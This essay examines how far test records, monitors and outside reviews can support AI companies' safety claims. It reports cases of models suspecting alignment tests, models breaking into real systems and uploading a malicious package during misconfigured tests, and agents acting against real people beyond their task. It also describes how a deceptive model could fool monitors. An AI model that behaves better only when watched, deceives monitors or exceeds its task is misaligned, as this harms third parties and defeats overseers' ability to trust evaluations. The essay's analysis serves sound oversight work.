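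Opinions differ on how much the review achieved. DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to it, according to a comment in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. A critical commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* examined the study's methods, ethics and claims. Its writer asks in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* what standards should apply when a company presents a large model as a scientific achievement.

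*Nature* used the occasion to invite other companies to submit their models for peer review, in an editorial titled "Bring us your LLMs". The editorial argued that outside referees could check developers' claims and restrain hype. Zhu Xiaohu, an AI safety researcher in Shanghai, expected the R1 paper to become "a template" for Chinese companies, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025).

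Few developers have followed DeepSeek in putting a model through journal review. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof, a specialised system for proving mathematical theorems, in *Nature* in November 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, followed in January 2026 with Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video. None of the main chatbot models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have gone through a journal's review. One likely reason is that journals publish more slowly than companies release new models. By the time *Nature* printed the R1 paper, DeepSeek had replaced R1 in its app with a newer model, V3.1.

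## Company claims that an AI system is safe

*Nature*'s referees asked DeepSeek to say more about the safety of R1. Other developers publish safety reports without going through a journal. Their most important claims are that a model will never, or only extremely rarely, break into other people's computers, work against the company that runs it or help someone build a weapon. Use is a poor test of such claims. A single break-in refutes the claim that there will be none, but each day without one supports it only slightly, and the company has to decide whether to release the model before the public has used it.

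### What a clean record is worth

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its sessions, the chance of no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if *n* sessions produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. For example, after thirty clean runs of the invented training method, training could still collapse in up to about 10% of runs.

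A system that completes a million sessions without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 per million. At that rate, it would fail 3,600 times in 1.2 billion sessions, which a popular chatbot can reach in a week.

The rule assumes that the sessions are independent and representative of real use. A million sessions in which the same thousand customers repeat similar requests contain much less information than a million unrelated ones. If no tester poses as a criminal, passing the tests is little evidence of what the model would do for criminals. The rule also assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6 per million. A weakness that the model quietly put into a customer's code might go unnoticed for years.

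Engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft. The usual target for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that target, or about 342,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such low rates.

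Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about a program, and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of surviving another *t* hours and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving another 1,000*t* hours. An engineer who is much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the program works.

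Evidence from use accumulates much faster for chatbots than for aircraft. With a billion sessions a week, anyone looking for failures that happen once in ten million sessions would soon find some. But this evidence comes only after release, which is too late if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

### New models and models that suspect a test

A clean safety record is direct evidence only about the version of an AI system that earned it, and a new version can follow within months. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and had published one of its successor, Mythos 5.1, by September 1. Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the current ones have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. Littlewood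 and Strigini examined this kind of argument for ordinary software and found that it gave weak support for very low failure rates. It may be weaker still for AI, since Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Companies can also argue that a model is not capable of causing a disaster, whatever its tendencies, which is another absence claim. In June METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably run research projects lasting several weeks on its own, partly because the model chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended task.

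A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

In the worst case, a model would suspect a test in 96% of test cases but never in real use, and would always behave well when it suspected one. Only 40 of 1,000 clean tests would then be evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. The problem would be much smaller if the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, or if it suspected one just as often in real use. Testers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use and whether suspicion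 changes its behavior.

Besides testing a model, developers use monitors, often other AI models, to read what it does and block dangerous actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of hidden misalignment and that the monitors would miss a misaligned model's harmful act 10% of the time. The combined risk is 0.5%. But a model that can deceive testers may also be good at deceiving monitors. If the monitors would miss 60% of such a model's harmful acts, the risk is 3%.

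Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to aircraft that carry several independently written programs, which vote on what to do. The scheme depends on the programs failing independently, and nobody can confirm that they do by testing for rare failures. In AI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch AI agents and found that many are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

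### Break-ins during the 2026 tests

In 2026 AI companies learned that some of their models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

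Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

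Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, so four cases in that total is not a failure rate. The search also relied on one Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by others, so it may have missed whatever Claude models tend to overlook.

The January case also shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence of safety. In an early 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident. That was reasonable, but an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system during a test, and nobody knew until August.

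A separate incident occurred at AISI, where testers had deliberately given the models internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. AISI admits in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents "took sustained action against real people" beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after restricting internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

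Companies and critics then disagreed about what the incidents meant. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked this back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By September it had judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

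The later account is more convincing. A misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. The models behaved worse because they were too sure that the systems were not real, which complicates the worry that a model may behave better when it suspects a test than it would in real use.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" in August and attributed the change to the incidents. The incidents made the estimate more accurate, but only after models had entered other people's systems, which a safety claim is supposed to rule out.

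### Outside reviews of safety reports

Since late 2025 Anthropic has asked outsiders to review its arguments as well as its models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, whose reviewers had seen both the full and the redacted versions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a pilot study, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them.

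These reviews can resemble a good referee's report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI might speed up research dangerously before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field. It published its original review alongside one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

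METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

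This is at most a qualified endorsement, because a conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities becomes weaker with each more capable model. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the methods would give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is not. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only 84% sure after reading the verdict.

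The table compares a typical journal review with two of METR's reviews. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company could lose control of systems that improve too fast.

| | Journal review | Jurkovic and colleagues, October | METR, November |
|---|---|---|---|
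| What reviewers see | The manuscript, sometimes data and code | The company's internal risk report | The internal report and much other private data |
| How they get the job | An editor picks them | By agreement with the company | By agreement with the company |
| Power to block | The editor can refuse the paper | None over the report or the models | None over the report or the models |
| Who can cut the review | Usually irrelevant, since it stays private | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and did neither | Anthropic could redact it, and did |
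| What the public sees | Usually only that the paper passed | The whole review | The main conclusions and a description of what is missing |

METR's reviewers had more access than most referees and published more of their findings. They were less independent, since they could work only with the company's consent. Neither review could stop publication or deployment, and both came after the report was public and the models were in use, so they were closer to post-publication review.

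### Redactions and independence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is legitimate because publishing a faster way to train models could increase the risk METR was assessing. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, much as they trust a journal that keeps its referees' reports secret. METR was allowed to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

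Even a heavily redacted review can contradict a company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. The August report had said they had not. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, though it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that the review caused the change.

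Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can judge it and more easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and admits that they fall short of this ideal. In a report on an OpenAI incident, for example, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" safety claims is the right aim yet, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

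The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on October 15 Anthropic announced it was giving six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such arrangements for all leading developers and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

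Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR is also small, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. According to a note by METR (2026), it evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary of the evaluation, though METR approved the final version.

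Journal referees also come from small communities and often know the authors. METR has at least criticized Anthropic's evidence openly, which is some sign of independence, though that criticism can't reveal questions a friendly reviewer never thought to ask. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's supervision whenever it wants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

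An evaluator also depends on the willingness of the company's staff to talk. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. The researchers say they fear that the episode has discouraged open disagreement. Whichever account is right, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a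 reason to say less.

### Safety cases and compulsory audits

In November OpenAI said it had begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes followed an eleven-day pause in training its most capable models, which came after a research model gained limited internet access.

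A good safety case can replace part of a claim that something never happens with a claim that a safeguard works. Counting sessions without misuse can't show that a model would never misuse an internet connection, but engineers can show that a training system has no live connection and test the barrier by attacking it. OpenAI says its strongest models continually test the containment. But OpenAI is making the case about its own models, and a barrier can't protect against a model that needs the internet to do its job, as released models often do.

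According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by refusing consent, which answers one of Gyges's objections. The auditors will still need clear standards. Financial auditors have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, but Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without such methods, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own safety policy and still not know whether the model was safe.
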